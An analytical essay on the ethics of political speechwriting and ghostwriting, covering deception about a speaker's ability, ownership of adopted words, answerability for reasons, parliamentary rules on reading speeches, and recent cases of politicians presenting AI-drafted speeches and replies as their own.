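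Knowing that politicians use speechwriters also doesn't settle what people believe about a particular speech. McGrath asks how a voter could tell whether a line came from the candidate or a hired writer. Someone who knows all about speechwriters may still credit the candidate with an especially apt phrase. The students in Riley and Brown's study assumed that the speaker had been actively involved, which listeners can't check. Knapp and Hulbert describe the chief executive of a $50 billion company who read out a speech on the ethics of her industry that she had never seen before. Her audience presumably knew that executives employ writers, but probably not that she was reading the speech for the first time.

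The "everyone knows" reply therefore works well against the charge that speakers hide that they use speechwriters, but poorly against the charge that they hide how little they contributed. Speechwriters seem to agree. Most of those Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed rejected Bormann's view, one calling it "stupid", but some said that ethical problems begin when the speaker and the writer have not worked together enough.

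### Whether the deception is wrong

Step 3 is usually true in that a politician knows he didn't write his speech. It is less clear whether he knows that listeners think he did, though some politicians have tried to make them think so. A few days before his inauguration in 1933, Franklin Roosevelt copied out Raymond Moley's typed draft of the address by hand to spare the feelings of another adviser, Louis Howe, and Moley burned the typescript. But Roosevelt also attached a note to the handwritten copy, saying that he had started it at about 9 p.m. and finished at 1.30 a.m. Several biographers credited him with sole authorship. Moley learned of the note only in 1964 and published his own evidence two years later. The note was plainly deceptive, even if speechwriting in general is not.

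Most speakers simply don't mention their speechwriter, and their motive is harder to judge. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites the speechwriting scholar Jerry Tarver, who thought that most speeches would lose much of their effect if the speaker closed by thanking the person who wrote them. If the audience already knew about the speechwriter and didn't mind, it is not obvious why the thanks would do any harm. Part of the explanation may be innocent, since a speaker asking people to follow him doesn't want to end by crediting his staff. But Gallicano and colleagues think that communicators who hide a ghostwriter because readers would otherwise lose interest intend to deceive.

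As for step 4, whether it is seriously wrong to benefit from a false belief depends on whether the audience relies on that belief. A teacher sets a paper only to find out what a student can do, so a bought paper defeats its purpose. In a finance minister's budget speech, the new tax rates are the same whoever wrote it, and few listeners use the speech to judge the minister's prose. McGrath's comparison fits campaigns better, especially a little-known candidate's first big speech, which voters do use to find out what she is like.

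In 1964 Don Oberdorfer of *The New York Times* asked whether ghostwritten speeches endanger democracy by deceiving citizens. His answer, reprinted in Pro Rhetoric's *From “Oratorical Inflation” … to Rhetorical Recession?*, was "probably not". He argued that televised debates, press conferences and reporters' access to officials would soon expose an incompetent who relied on a ghostwriter. This argument is strong for presidents, whom journalists question constantly, but much weaker for junior legislators, whom they rarely interview.

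### Articles, books and letters

Some critics accept ghostwritten speeches but not ghostwritten opinion articles. The American Conservative's *The Ethics of Ghostwriting* quotes the journalist Dan Gillmor, who calls a false byline "an outright, direct lie", since a byline, unlike a speech, names an author. The media critic Dan Kennedy argues in Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* that a candidate at least has to say the words of a speech, but may never have seen an article that carries his name.

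Kennedy's reason is the better one. Harding hadn't read his speech in advance, but he noticed the problem as he spoke and could disown the words immediately. Ron Paul had no such chance. Knapp and Hulbert report that newsletters published under his name around 1990 contained racist passages, and that when they resurfaced during his 2012 presidential campaign, he said he had not written them and didn't know who had. If that is true, readers were mistaken about his views, which is worse than crediting him with a writer's skill.

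Gillmor's claim depends on how readers understand a politician's byline. One of Kennedy's readers replied that staff write signed articles for elected officials all the time, and compared him to a clergyman who takes *Gulliver's Travels* for a factual report and doubts parts of it. The American Conservative suggested, half seriously, that politicians could keep their bylines if they wrote as "we", since a campaign is a large organisation. But no survey cited here shows that newspaper readers know that staff write these articles, and the blog figures suggest that only about half would. An article that the politician planned, corrected and approved is therefore not much worse than a speech he treated the same way, but an article he never saw is much worse.

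Books lead people to form stronger beliefs about a politician's ability than speeches do, because people admire authors for having written their books. John F. Kennedy won the 1957 Pulitzer Prize for *Profiles in Courage*. When rumours spread that Ted Sorensen had written it, Sorensen swore in an affidavit that he was not the author. He later disclosed that he had drafted most of the chapters, which Kennedy then revised, and had received half of the royalties. He still insisted that Kennedy was the author. The book helped to make a young senator look like a serious historian, and the prize rewarded the ability that was in doubt, whereas politicians don't normally win literary prizes for ghostwritten speeches. Naming the collaborator on the cover would have removed most of the problem.

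The recipient of a personal letter cares little about its prose style and takes it as a sign that the writer thought about her. Pro Rhetoric's *Ghostwriters are a hazard to historians* quotes a book in which James Reston Jr. reports that Lyndon Johnson's office wrote even his weekly letter to his mother. Biographers later used those letters as evidence about his feelings for her. A ghostwritten reply to a constituent deceives in the same way if it describes how moved the official was by a letter he never read, but a reply on office letterhead that sets out his policy need not deceive anyone.

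The identity of the hidden writer can matter too. In 2014 a scandal broke over a letter in which Oklahoma's attorney general, Scott Pruitt, accused federal regulators of overestimating air pollution from energy companies in his state. Devon Energy, one of the companies with money at stake, had drafted it. Knapp and Hulbert point out that the main problem was who had written the letter, rather than the ghostwriting itself. The regulators had reason to think they were reading the independent judgment of a state's lawyer, but they were reading the company's case. Even if Pruitt agreed with every word, the letter misled them about whose argument it was.

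### Councillors who suddenly write well

Recent complaints about AI drafting repeat Bormann's charge. The Critic's *Politicians — stop using AI!* describes councillors and assembly members in Northern Ireland whose posts used to be brief or barely coherent and who now publish long, polished arguments. It argues that these politicians mislead voters about their knowledge and ability, and that people who notice they can't speak as well as they post "feel lied to". It doesn't count such cases, but its complaint is about ability, where Bormann's argument is strongest.

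In Germany, the social ethicist Elmar Nass responded to reports that Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia, and Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, had used AI to draft speeches and articles. According to osna.fm's *Ethicist Warns*, Nass accepts AI for research and for improving phrases, but objects when it writes whole blocks of text or supplies the line of argument. He mainly worries that machines will come to dominate political debate. His distinction is also a sensible test for deception, because listeners can still hear a politician's own reasoning if he borrows only phrases. By that test, a minister who takes a whole argument from a human speechwriter misleads people just as much as one who takes it from AI.

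The "everyone knows" reply is weaker for these councillors than for a president. Everyone may know that presidents have speechwriters, but hardly any councillor ever had one, so constituents had good reason to take a well-argued post as the councillor's own. They also can't easily tell which posts had help. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), a survey of 1,147 US citizens, only 40% thought they could detect AI writing even somewhat well.

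A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a third of councillors are able thinkers who always post good arguments, and that the other two-thirds manage a good post only one time in ten. A voter who sees a good post should then put the chance that its author is able at

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1) ≈ 83%

Now suppose that half of the less able councillors start using a chatbot that always gives them a good post. As a group they now produce good posts 55% of the time, and the chance falls to

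(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.55) ≈ 48%

A voter who hasn't heard about the chatbots still estimates 83%, when the accurate figure is 48%. This overestimate is the false belief that Bormann objected to. Voters who learn about the chatbots lower their estimate to 48% and are no longer deceived on average, but they have lost a useful way of telling councillors apart. A councillor who writes her own posts now gets less credit for them than she deserves, and she has to show her ability at public meetings, where nobody can draft her answers.

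## The view that politicians own the words they adopt

Many speechwriters think a speech belongs to the politician who gives it, whoever wrote it, just as a contract binds the person who signs it even if a lawyer drafted every clause. On their view, the speech is the politician's because he adopts it and is accountable for it. Adopting a speech means accepting it as his own position, and being accountable means he is open to blame or penalty if what he said proves false or harmful.

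Bormann asked what a speech reveals about the speaker's mind, while defenders of adoption ask who is answerable for it. If a minister promises a town a new hospital, the town can hold him to the promise even if an aide thought of it. Most speechwriters go further and infer that, because the words are his in this sense, he does nothing wrong by speaking them.

### Speaking through a spokesperson

In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones, and Obama denied it through his spokesman, Kevin Lewis. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses this example in *Proxy Assertion* to explain how one person's words can commit another. In proxy assertion, you assert something through someone you have authorised to speak for you.

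Ludwig compares speaking through a spokesperson to granting a power of attorney. If you authorise an agent to sell your house while you are abroad, you have sold it once she signs the papers. Her signature has this effect only because the people involved accept the arrangement, just as a banknote is worth twenty dollars only because people treat it that way. A spokesperson's words work like this only if the principal has appointed her and the audience understands how spokespeople work and knows that she is one. Her statement then commits the principal as if he had made it himself, even if he is asleep when she makes it. Listeners may rely on it, and they can call him to account if he doesn't believe it or act on it.

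The principal also takes the blame for a lie. Richard Nixon's spokesman once said that nobody had put a certain decision before the president. Ludwig argues that if Nixon knew this was false, Nixon was the one responsible for the lie, even if the spokesman didn't believe it either. The spokesman only had to believe he was saying what Nixon wanted.

Ludwig says a spokesperson who chooses her own words is rather like a ghostwriter. The principal can't have intended the exact wording of her answer to a question he never heard, so Ludwig thinks the principal is committed only to the gist. He can disavow any detail he left to her and anything that goes beyond her instructions. In 2017, for example, nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to its spokesman Sean Spicer's claim that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons". The principal can also endorse her words afterwards.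 If he knows what she said and doesn't object, people will often take his silence as agreement.

Ghostwriting reverses the roles. The politician speaks and somebody else supplies the words, so giving a ghostwritten speech is ordinary assertion, not proxy assertion. If Lewis had said "I never ordered surveillance", "I" would have meant Lewis, but when Obama read out a line by Jon Favreau, "I" meant Obama.

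The commitment in Ludwig's account carries over to politicians who use speechwriters, and it is even easier to create. A spokesperson can't commit anyone unless the audience knows her role, but a politician is committed to what he says even if the audience has never heard of his speechwriter. Hiding the speechwriter may deceive people about the politician's talents, but it doesn't make his promises less binding.

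Adopting a speechwriter's words holds a politician to a stricter standard than speaking through a spokesperson. He does not have the same leeway over details, because once he has said every word himself he can hardly distance himself from the wording by claiming that someone else chose it. He also has to believe what he says, whereas a spokesperson only has to convey it faithfully.

Signed articles, posts and letters are harder to classify. If the politician approved the text, signing it is much like saying it. If an aide published it in his name and he never saw it, he has asserted nothing himself. Nor is it proper proxy assertion, since readers don't know that an aide is speaking for him. The best reason to hold him to it would be that he later learned what it said and didn't correct it. This is why it matters so much when Ron Paul found out about the racist passages in his newsletters,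 and what he did about them.

### When an office speaks

In 1985, the year after Haiman reopened the debate, the communication scholar Matthew Seeger defended speechwriting on different grounds in "Ghostbusting: Exorcising the Great Man Spirit from the Speechwriting Debate". According to Świątczak-Wasilewska, Seeger traced the charge of deception to Aristotle's view of ethos, the character a speaker projects, and to the Roman ideal of the perfect orator. On this view, a modern leader speaks as the holder of an office, with an organisation behind him, and the mistake is to credit the speech to a single great mind.

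The Aboriginal leader Noel Pearson made a similar point about Australian prime ministers in 2012. In Cape York Partnership's *Keating and the speech we had to have*, he argued that Australians mistake their leaders' formal speeches for personal outpourings, when prime ministers "speak for an enduring office".

Ludwig's work on groups shows how an office can mean what it says even if the person speaking has doubts. His example is a chess club that will meet in the library on Fridays if the library is central, the time suits people and the facilities are good enough. A third of the members think the library isn't central, another third dislike the time, and the rest find the facilities poor. Each condition wins a two-thirds majority, so the club announces that all three are met, though no member believes this. Ludwig counts the announcement as sincere if the members are committed to acting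 on it. A minister who lost the argument in cabinet can likewise read out the agreed policy without lying, as long as the government intends to carry it out.

This works well for government policy, but not for a minister's claim that he wept when he met flood victims, because no cabinet decision can make a claim about himself true. It also doesn't work for a candidate, who doesn't hold the office yet and is asking voters to choose him over somebody else, so they have good reason to care about him as an individual.

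Seeger and Haiman both seem to have disliked the cult of the exceptional leader. Haiman thought ghostwriting encouraged it, while Seeger thought people objected to ghostwriting only because they already believed in exceptional leaders. Both could be right. Leaders who openly credited their staff would largely satisfy both of them.

### What speechwriters owe

If the speaker owns the speech, the writer's duties should mostly be to the speaker. That is largely true of the duties in the Professional Speechwriters Association's *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics* (2020), which opens by admitting that speechwriting "is and always will be ethically fraught". Speechwriters must not plagiarise, and they must keep clients' business as confidential as the clients expect, disclose conflicts of interest and, if they are freelance, explain their fees. They must also tell clients where their material comes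 from, including any from AI, as fully as the clients demand, but the Code doesn't require anyone to tell the audience.

Two of the rules do protect listeners. Writers must respect the audience's time and consider its needs, and they must confront a client who asks them to include deceptive or false material. The Code doesn't cover what a writer should do if the client insists. A lawyer may not offer evidence she knows to be false, but a speechwriter who has objected once seems to have done what the Code requires. The Code also doesn't require writers to make sure the client has read the speech, although the profession's main defence depends on the client having done so.

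The 20 speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey rely on that defence. One, who wrote for the head of a British university, said that nobody should deliver a speech he doesn't "entirely endorse/own/feel comfortable with", and that given this, "There is no deception". That conclusion depends on the speaker's endorsement, and other answers suggest that this condition isn't always met. A Swedish prime minister's writer described hours of conversation and a boss who corrects whatever he doesn't mean, but a writer for the Canadian government said that the approval process often edits out the speaker's authenticity. Świątczak-Wasilewska recruited respondents through professional conferences, so they are probably more committed to the craft than most speechwriters, and they were judging their own work.

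She also asked whether they would write a speech against their own convictions, and most of the political writers said they would. A Dutch prime minister's writer had done so "a million times" and called speechwriting a trade. A Norwegian government writer thought it a duty to help any elected politician carry out his policies, and an Australian found it healthy to argue for the other side. They are supported by Ludwig's account, on which someone who writes "I will cut taxes" for another person to say has not promised to cut taxes, and isn't lying if she hopes the speaker won't.

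Some American business speechwriters were less willing, and named tobacco companies, anti-abortion groups and Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, as clients they would refuse. One, an atheist, had written a closing appeal to God without qualms but would resign rather than write a speech meant to harm people. That seems a sensible place to draw the line. The speaker's ownership of the words explains why the writer isn't lying, but she is still responsible for helping.

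### Keating, Watson and the Redfern speech

Paul Keating gave the speech on 10 December 1992 in Redfern, then the centre of Aboriginal life in Sydney, to launch the International Year of the World's Indigenous People. Over some heckling, he said that non-Aboriginal Australians had taken the land, brought disease and alcohol, and "committed the murders". No earlier prime minister had accepted responsibility in this way.

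Keating's speechwriter, the historian Don Watson, wrote the text. Tom Clark (2013), in *Paul Keating's Redfern Park speech and its rhetorical legacy*, examined the copy that Keating read from. Keating had changed only a few words, and most of his marks showed where to pause and what to stress. Watson has said that the draft skipped the usual checks by the prime minister's office and that only Keating read the final version. He thinks advisers would otherwise have softened its boldest lines.

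Keating spoke at the launch of Watson's 2002 memoir of his time in government, *Recollections of a Bleeding Heart*, but hated the book and broke off contact. They quarrelled again in 2010, when Australia's national sound archive honoured the speech. Watson said he had written it "basically overnight" and that Keating was the only politician with the courage to deliver it, according to the Professional Speechwriters Association's *Former leader accuses speechwriter of violating anonymity contract*. Keating replied that the sentiments, "the core of its authority and authorship, were mine". He also accused Watson of breaking a contract under which speechwriters share in power in return for anonymity.

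Keating and Watson disagreed less about ownership than their row suggests. Watson wrote, while still working for Keating, that the only rule of speechwriting was that "ownership resides in the speaker". Davis, in *Glyn Davis reviews Recollections of a Bleeding Heart*, reports that Watson has his own "contract" in mind, under which leaders own their speeches regardless of who writes them. Watson thought his memoir was consistent with it, because he had never denied that the speech was Keating's, only that Keating had written it.

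By insisting that the sentiments were his own, Keating claimed ownership because of what he had put into the speech, and not just because he had adopted it. If adoption were enough, it wouldn't matter where the sentiments came from, just as a signatory doesn't need to have thought of the clauses. Pearson's account partly supports him. Pearson describes the subject as one that had long been "gnawing at his soul", and recalls that the following year Keating defended Aboriginal land rights even against his own party.

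But Watson contributed ideas too. In Speakola's *We committed the murders. We took the children*, he describes the speech as basic Australian history, like a lecture he had given a dozen times as an academic, and says he had already written about frontier killings in a book. Goffman's author chooses both the sentiments and the words. Here the two men seem to have chosen the sentiments together, with Watson choosing nearly all the words.

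Watson's recollections also contain Keating's best argument for owning the speech. Watson didn't expect it to be a big deal, and wasn't sure whether an earlier prime minister had already said the same. Michael Richardson's *Ghosting Politics* (2017) quotes Watson's memoir, which says Keating read the words over breakfast and went to Redfern "knowing better than I did what it would mean to say them". Keating understood the commitment and made it anyway. Unlike Watson, he also had to answer to voters, and Clark counts such gestures among the leading reasons many of them deserted him before he lost the 1996 election.

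Joel Deane, who wrote speeches for two premiers of Victoria, sided with Keating. He argued in Crikey (2010) that the words belong to the speechmaker and that without the performance, what Watson wrote "is just words". He is right that the speech needed a prime minister to give it, but the wording also mattered a great deal. Clark points out that Keating, usually a dazzling improviser, read this speech rather stiffly from paper, and that later commentators nearly always discuss its wording and hardly ever its delivery.

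Ted Sorensen honored the kind of contract Keating had in mind. He worked with Kennedy for eleven years, and Richardson writes that after the assassination the Kennedy family tried to diminish Sorensen's role to protect the president's legend. Even so, he kept deflecting questions about famous lines and calling Kennedy the author of a book whose chapters Sorensen had mostly drafted.

If adopting a speech makes it the speaker's, though, it isn't clear why the writer has to keep quiet. Kennedy would have been just as committed to "Ask not" if everyone had known who thought of it, and Watson's disclosures did not reduce Keating's responsibility for the Redfern speech. Confidentiality does have other uses, since a leader needs to be able to try out bad ideas on his staff in private. But silence about who wrote a finished, famous line mainly protects the speaker's credit for the wording, and adopting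 the line doesn't entitle him to that credit.

### Unread speeches

Adoption is weakest when the speaker hasn't read the words he adopts. The US Supreme Court created a similar problem in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders*, a 2011 securities case. Investors alleged that an advisory firm had caused false statements about trading policy to appear in the prospectus of a mutual fund it managed. The court compared the firm to a speechwriter and ruled that only the fund had "made" the statements, because it had ultimate authority over them.

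The law professor Donald Langevoort, in *Lies Without Liars*, objects that this can leave nobody liable for a deliberate lie. The fund's independent directors seem to have believed the statements, so they had no intent to deceive. The firm allegedly knew they were false, but in the court's view it hadn't made them. The court closed part of this gap in 2019, when it held in *Lorenzo v. SEC* that someone who knowingly passes on another person's false statement to investors can be liable for fraud.

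An aide might put a figure she knows is false into a speech that the minister reads out without checking. The minister hasn't lied, and the aide hasn't said anything to the public. Defenders of the view that politicians own the words they adopt can reply that the minister is still responsible, just as a contract binds someone who signs it unread. But political penalties usually depend on what the politician knew. Under the UK's Ministerial Code, ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament should offer to resign, while those who do so by accident only have to correct the record. A minister who doesn't check his speeches therefore risks less than one who does.

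The comparison with contracts also fails here because a speaker tells listeners what he believes, whereas a contract only settles who owes what, and a signature is enough for that. In Ludwig's terms, anyone who asserts something represents himself as believing it. A politician can't honestly do that with a sentence he is seeing for the first time, unless he notices as he reads that he agrees with it, as Harding noticed that he didn't. Without that agreement, he has taken on the consequences of a position he doesn't really hold.

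### Borrowed eloquence and phrases that become policy

Adopting a speech is also a poor reason to praise a politician for its prose. Davis mentions *National Reconstruction*, a 1990 collection of speeches credited to the Australian prime minister Bob Hawke. Hawke's speechwriter, Graham Freudenberg, wrote all of them, as well as the introduction credited to Neville Wran, a state premier. Hawke could own the policies in the book, and Wran could own his opinion of them. But a reader who admired the difference between the two men's styles would have been admiring Freudenberg's writing in both cases.

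Nobody praises a signatory for drafting a contract, so defenders who compare adopting a speech to signing a contract should accept that the writer deserves the credit for the wording. In 2010 Watson credited Keating with the courage and himself with the writing, which is about right. This still gives Keating credit for the quality voters most needed to know about.

A different problem arises when a writer's phrase starts to shape policy. Clark argues that the Redfern speech set the terms in which Australians, including opponents of reconciliation, still discuss it. The speech set a "we" who did the dispossessing against the Aboriginal people who suffered it. Clark doubts that Keating or Watson invented this division, but thinks the speech established it. Richardson credits the speech with making possible the government's 2008 apology to Aboriginal people whom the state had taken from their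 families as children. Watson, who chose most of the speech's words, held no elected office and hadn't realised that they were new.

Keating's careful reading makes this case easier to defend than some others. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites research showing that since Lyndon Johnson's presidency, White House speechwriters have often had only weak links to the president and to policy discussions, and have known too little about the administration's aims. Ludwig allows that a principal can authorise someone to make policy by speaking for him, but he has to grant that power deliberately. A politician who approves a striking phrase because it sounds good may grant it by accident, and then he can't disown the phrase as a detail he left to somebody else. The clearance process exists partly to prevent this, but it would probably have prevented the Redfern speech as well.

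### "A human always has the final say"

Politicians have begun to defend AI drafting in the same way. In the summer of 2025 someone spotted Mike Reader, a Labour MP, using ChatGPT on a train to deal with constituents' problems. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* reports his reply that AI is acceptable in an MP's office with safeguards and if "a human always has the final say". He receives more than 500 emails a week and says many MPs use such tools every day for letters and speeches.

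Other MPs questioned this for different reasons. Charlotte Nichols, also Labour, thought getting staff to check everything by hand "sounds like more work, not less". The Conservative Ben Obese-Jecty said outsourcing casework to AI was as unacceptable as using an overseas call centre, so he would apparently object to some human help too. Luke Evans, another Conservative, gave the first AI-written speech in Parliament in 2022, but would worry if colleagues were outsourcing "either opinions or ideas". Strictly speaking, the adoption view doesn't rule that out, because a politician can adopt an opinion he got from a chatbot just as he can adopt one he got from Watson.

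The weak point in Reader's rule is that it lets any human have the final say. At two minutes each, 500 emails a week would take an MP almost 17 hours, so an assistant will usually approve the replies. That is fine if a reply goes out openly as the office's answer, since the assistant is then an authorised proxy and the constituent can see that. If it goes out as the MP's personal reply, it presents a position as the MP's when someone else had the final say.

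An MP always has the final say over a speech, because he can stop at any sentence. This is true even when he is reading the text for the first time, so Reader's rule permits that as well as a speech he has carefully considered. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to ask the MP why he believes what he has just said.

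## The view that politicians must be able to defend what they say

Some people accept speechwriting as long as the politician can explain why he believes what he says. They would let him leave the wording to an aide or a chatbot, but not the reasons. On their view, he holds power over the people he is addressing, so he owes them, and his opponents, an explanation he can give himself.

On this view, politicians must be answerable for what they say, meaning that they are able and obliged to give reasons for it when challenged. Answerability is harder to acquire than accountability. A minister who reads out a figure he never checked is accountable for it at once, because people can blame him if it is wrong, but he isn't answerable for it until he can say where it came from.

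Bormann's imaginary candidate, who got his humour from one aide and his intelligence from another, could meet this standard if he understood his speech well enough to defend it. The chief executive who read out a speech on business ethics that she had not seen beforehand might fail it, even if she agreed with every line.

### The duty to respond to a challenge

Part of the case for this view comes from philosophers of language, who often say that to assert something is to commit yourself to its truth. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), argues that they have often conflated two commitments. One is accountability, which he defines much as above. The other is "discursive responsibility", the duty to respond when somebody fairly asks "Is that true?" or "Do you really know that?" A speaker can respond by giving reasons, deferring to someone whose word he relied on, or taking the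 claim back.

Marsili traces the idea of accountability to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared asserting something to signing a contract. Defenders of adoption make the same comparison. But it leaves out the duty to respond, since nobody asks a person who signs a contract to show that its clauses are true.

The more firmly a speaker makes a claim, the more he has to defend. If he says he guesses that rents will fall, an opponent can ask why he thinks so, but he can answer "Is that true?" by saying he only thinks it likely. He can't give that answer if he has said flatly that rents will fall. Speeches are full of flat statements, partly because hedges sound weak from a podium, so a politician who reads a confident draft may commit himself to defending more than he would have chosen to in conversation.

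Marsili describes a duty to respond, but a speaker can have a duty he is unable to meet, just as someone with no money can be bound by a promise to repay a loan. The view that politicians must be *able* to defend what they say therefore depends on a further claim, that it is wrong to take on a duty you have good reason to think you can't meet. This claim seems right for speeches as well as loans.

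But a speaker can also meet Marsili's duty by retracting. A minister could withdraw each argument as soon as an opponent attacked it and carry on with the policy. That would be enough in a conversation between friends, but it would leave the people who have to live under the policy without a reason for it.

### Why people in power owe reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens have a "duty of civility". When they argue about basic rights and justice, they should be able to explain to one another how the policies they support rest on political values that others could reasonably accept. Rawls considered this a moral duty and not a legal one, because enforcing it by law would conflict with free speech. In a later essay he applied the idea particularly to judges, officials and candidates. He mentioned the public oratory of both candidates and their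 campaign managers, so he evidently didn't assume that candidates work out their arguments alone.

Rawls was mainly concerned with the kind of reasons people offer, so an aide could write a speech that meets his standard. The duty he describes also doesn't cover every subject, since he thought that much ordinary legislation on taxes and property raises no basic question of justice. In *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue for a broader requirement. Citizens and their representatives, they say, should justify the laws they would impose on one another, in public and in terms that the people affected can understand. Otherwise the government treats those people as objects to manage rather than as people who take part in governing.

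Neither book forbids ghostwriting. The argument against delegating reasons is that citizens respond to the reasons politicians give. They object, point out a consequence that nobody considered, or ask whether the same reason would justify something worse. A politician who can't follow these responses can't tell whether they should change his mind, so there is little point in arguing with him.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects in which language models summarised public opinion, drafted statements that most participants would support, predicted how individuals would vote, or moderated discussions. They concluded that nobody should automate the parts of democracy that are valuable for their own sake, though they thought AI could improve public discussion outside formal decision-making. They were not writing about speeches, and their argument gives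 no reason to object to an AI draft if a legislator's speech is only a way to give colleagues information. But if the speech is valuable because an elected person is explaining himself to the people he governs, he can't delegate the explaining without losing that value.

### Reasons that nobody owns

*Unowned Reasons*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, offers the most developed version of this view. It argues that the main danger generative AI poses to democracy is that official decisions will rest on unowned reasons, and that misinformation is a lesser danger. A reason is unowned if no identifiable person is obliged to defend, revise or withdraw it, so even a perfectly accurate reason can be unowned.

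The thesis of *Unowned Reasons* is about the reasons that government agencies, regulators and legislative staff give for binding decisions. It does not discuss speeches. Suppose a council refuses permission for a block of flats because the nearest junction can't take the traffic. An official signed the report, and the council followed its procedure. The builder appeals and asks how the council estimated the traffic. The official pasted that paragraph from a chatbot's draft, and nobody at the council can explain it. *Unowned Reasons* calls this "answerability theater", in which the signatures and procedures remain but nobody can defend the decision.

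The thesis proposes that, in such cases, a reason should not count towards the decision if nobody can really defend it. In the example, the council would have to drop the traffic argument and see whether its other reasons were enough. The rule applies when an institution relies on a reason, not when somebody writes it, so an official who received the same paragraph from a chatbot and then learned how to do the traffic calculation could keep it.

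The rule will sometimes exclude a good reason. The junction may really be too small, and the builder could perhaps confirm that himself. But unless someone can say how the council reached its conclusion, the builder can't show that it counted the wrong road, and the council won't know when to reconsider. Losing some good reasons seems acceptable when a decision binds people, particularly because an official can usually avoid this by spending an afternoon on the calculation.

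Much human work would also fail this test, including a consultant's report that a department signs without understanding. The thesis singles out generative AI because it can produce, on a very large scale, text that looks like a justification. An official who had to write the traffic paragraph himself would at least have had to come up with some content for it.

The rule needs some adjustment for speeches, since a speech seldom binds anyone by itself. Ministers' speeches come closest to doing so. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1992), British courts have been able to consult a minister's clear statement to Parliament when the wording of a law is ambiguous. A sentence that a minister read out without understanding could therefore help decide someone's tax bill. For other speeches, the natural equivalent is that speakers should cut any claim that neither they nor anyone they can name could defend.

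### Rules against reading speeches

Parliaments tried to stop members from reading out prepared speeches well before chatbots existed. Erskine May, the standard guide to procedure at Westminster, long held that members could refresh their memories from notes but could not read their speeches. The House of Commons of Canada's *Rules of Order and Decorum* explains that the custom was meant to maintain the "cut and thrust of debate", in which each speaker responds to the arguments of previous speakers. A member who wrote a speech the day before can't do that without departing from the text.

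Canadian members were already breaking the custom of not reading speeches in 1886, when the House passed a resolution against long speeches that resembled "carefully and elaborately prepared written essays". In 1956 the Speaker, Louis-René Beaudoin, set out the practice in a statement that the manual still calls definitive. Members could refer to notes. Ministers and party leaders could read important policy speeches, and new members could read their first speech. Members could also read when speaking in a language other than their mother tongue, on a technical subject, or in debates on the budget or the government's programme.

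Most of these exceptions make sense if the purpose is to check whether members understand their own arguments. Someone speaking a second language may know their reasons well and still need a script. The exception for ministers looks odd, because they hold the most power and so owe the fullest explanation, but it is easier to defend if they take questions afterwards, as ministers at Westminster do when they make a statement to the House. The script then puts the government's exact position on record, and members can test whether the minister can defend it.

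In 1936 the Earl of Crawford asked the House of Lords to deplore the growing practice of reading speeches as "alien to the custom of this House", and the House agreed (House of Lords, 1936). Guidance put to the House in 1970 repeated the point but accepted that many speakers would want "extended notes" (House of Lords, 1970). In 1993 a committee told the House that members seemed to be making more use of notes from outside organisations, and asked it to confirm that Lords speak for themselves and not for outside interests (House of Lords, 1993).

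These customs have mostly lapsed. Canadian Speakers now rarely stop anyone from reading, which the manual attributes to the growing demands on members' time. Smith, the Ottawa journalist, wants to bring back Beaudoin's limits. That would make it harder for members to recite a text they don't understand, but they could still memorise a script or turn it into very full notes. It would also favour quick talkers over members who know their subject but speak badly. Reading aloud is only a rough sign that a speaker can't defend his text, and asking him a question is a better test.

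Another Canadian rule is closer to the idea of owning one's reasons. A member who quotes from a private letter must either name the sender or take full responsibility for the contents, so the House knows whom to question.

### Bill Oliver's speech

On 9 June 2026 the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick (2026) debated a bill to create a consumer advocate for the energy sector. Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member, spoke against it for about 34 minutes, based on the official recording times listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026). He argued that people tend to expect more of advocates' offices than those offices have the power to deliver. *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026) reports that he then said "a more natural, flowing version of that section" and went straight on with the speech.

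The sentence was a chatbot's note to its user. A few minutes later Oliver read out a second note, introducing another improved version of a section. Lowering the Bar's *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?* reports that when he reached a third, which began "This section adds roughly", he stopped and said "excuse me". Nobody else in the chamber appears to have reacted. The speech attracted attention only in July, after people shared it online.

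Oliver then admitted using AI. In a statement on 29 July, which L'Écho de Laval (2026) carried in French, he said he hadn't reread the text carefully enough, but that the substance reflected his own feelings. Megan Mitton, a Green member, said voters had not elected legislators to have AI "write 40-minute speeches for us". She didn't think Oliver was the only one doing it.

Oliver read at least two sentences aloud without taking in what they meant, and nobody had properly checked the final text. He was only the animator of those sentences, since he can't have been asserting that one version of his speech flowed better than another. He would almost certainly have found the notes if he had rehearsed, so the slips are also good evidence that he hadn't.

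The notes are much weaker evidence about the rest of the speech. Oliver may well have believed that an energy advocate would disappoint people, and may have been able to say why. Someone could have asked him which existing advocates had raised false hopes, but there is no sign that anyone did. A person also seems to have worked on the draft. The first note contrasts the new version with "a series of short points", so somebody had probably asked the chatbot to turn a list into prose, and the list could have been Oliver's own.

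Politicians have made the same mistake without a chatbot. In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush told an audience in New Hampshire "Message: I care", apparently reading out a cue from his staff. Few people concluded from this that he had no economic policy to defend.

Rob Ashton's case is worse on this view, although it caused him less embarrassment. In January 2026 Ashton, a candidate for leader of Canada's New Democratic Party, invited questions on Reddit. A reader noticed that some of the replies looked AI-written, and he apologised, blaming an "overwhelming number of questions", according to Unpublished's *NDP leadership candidate apologizes for using AI to respond to Reddit questions* (2026). Oliver could still have defended the statement he used AI to make, whereas Ashton used AI to respond to challenges in a session held so that voters could hear his answers. He had said that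 his campaign team would help him, so readers could expect staff to write some of the replies, but they had more reason to expect that somebody on the team had thought about the question.

### One housing speech, produced four ways

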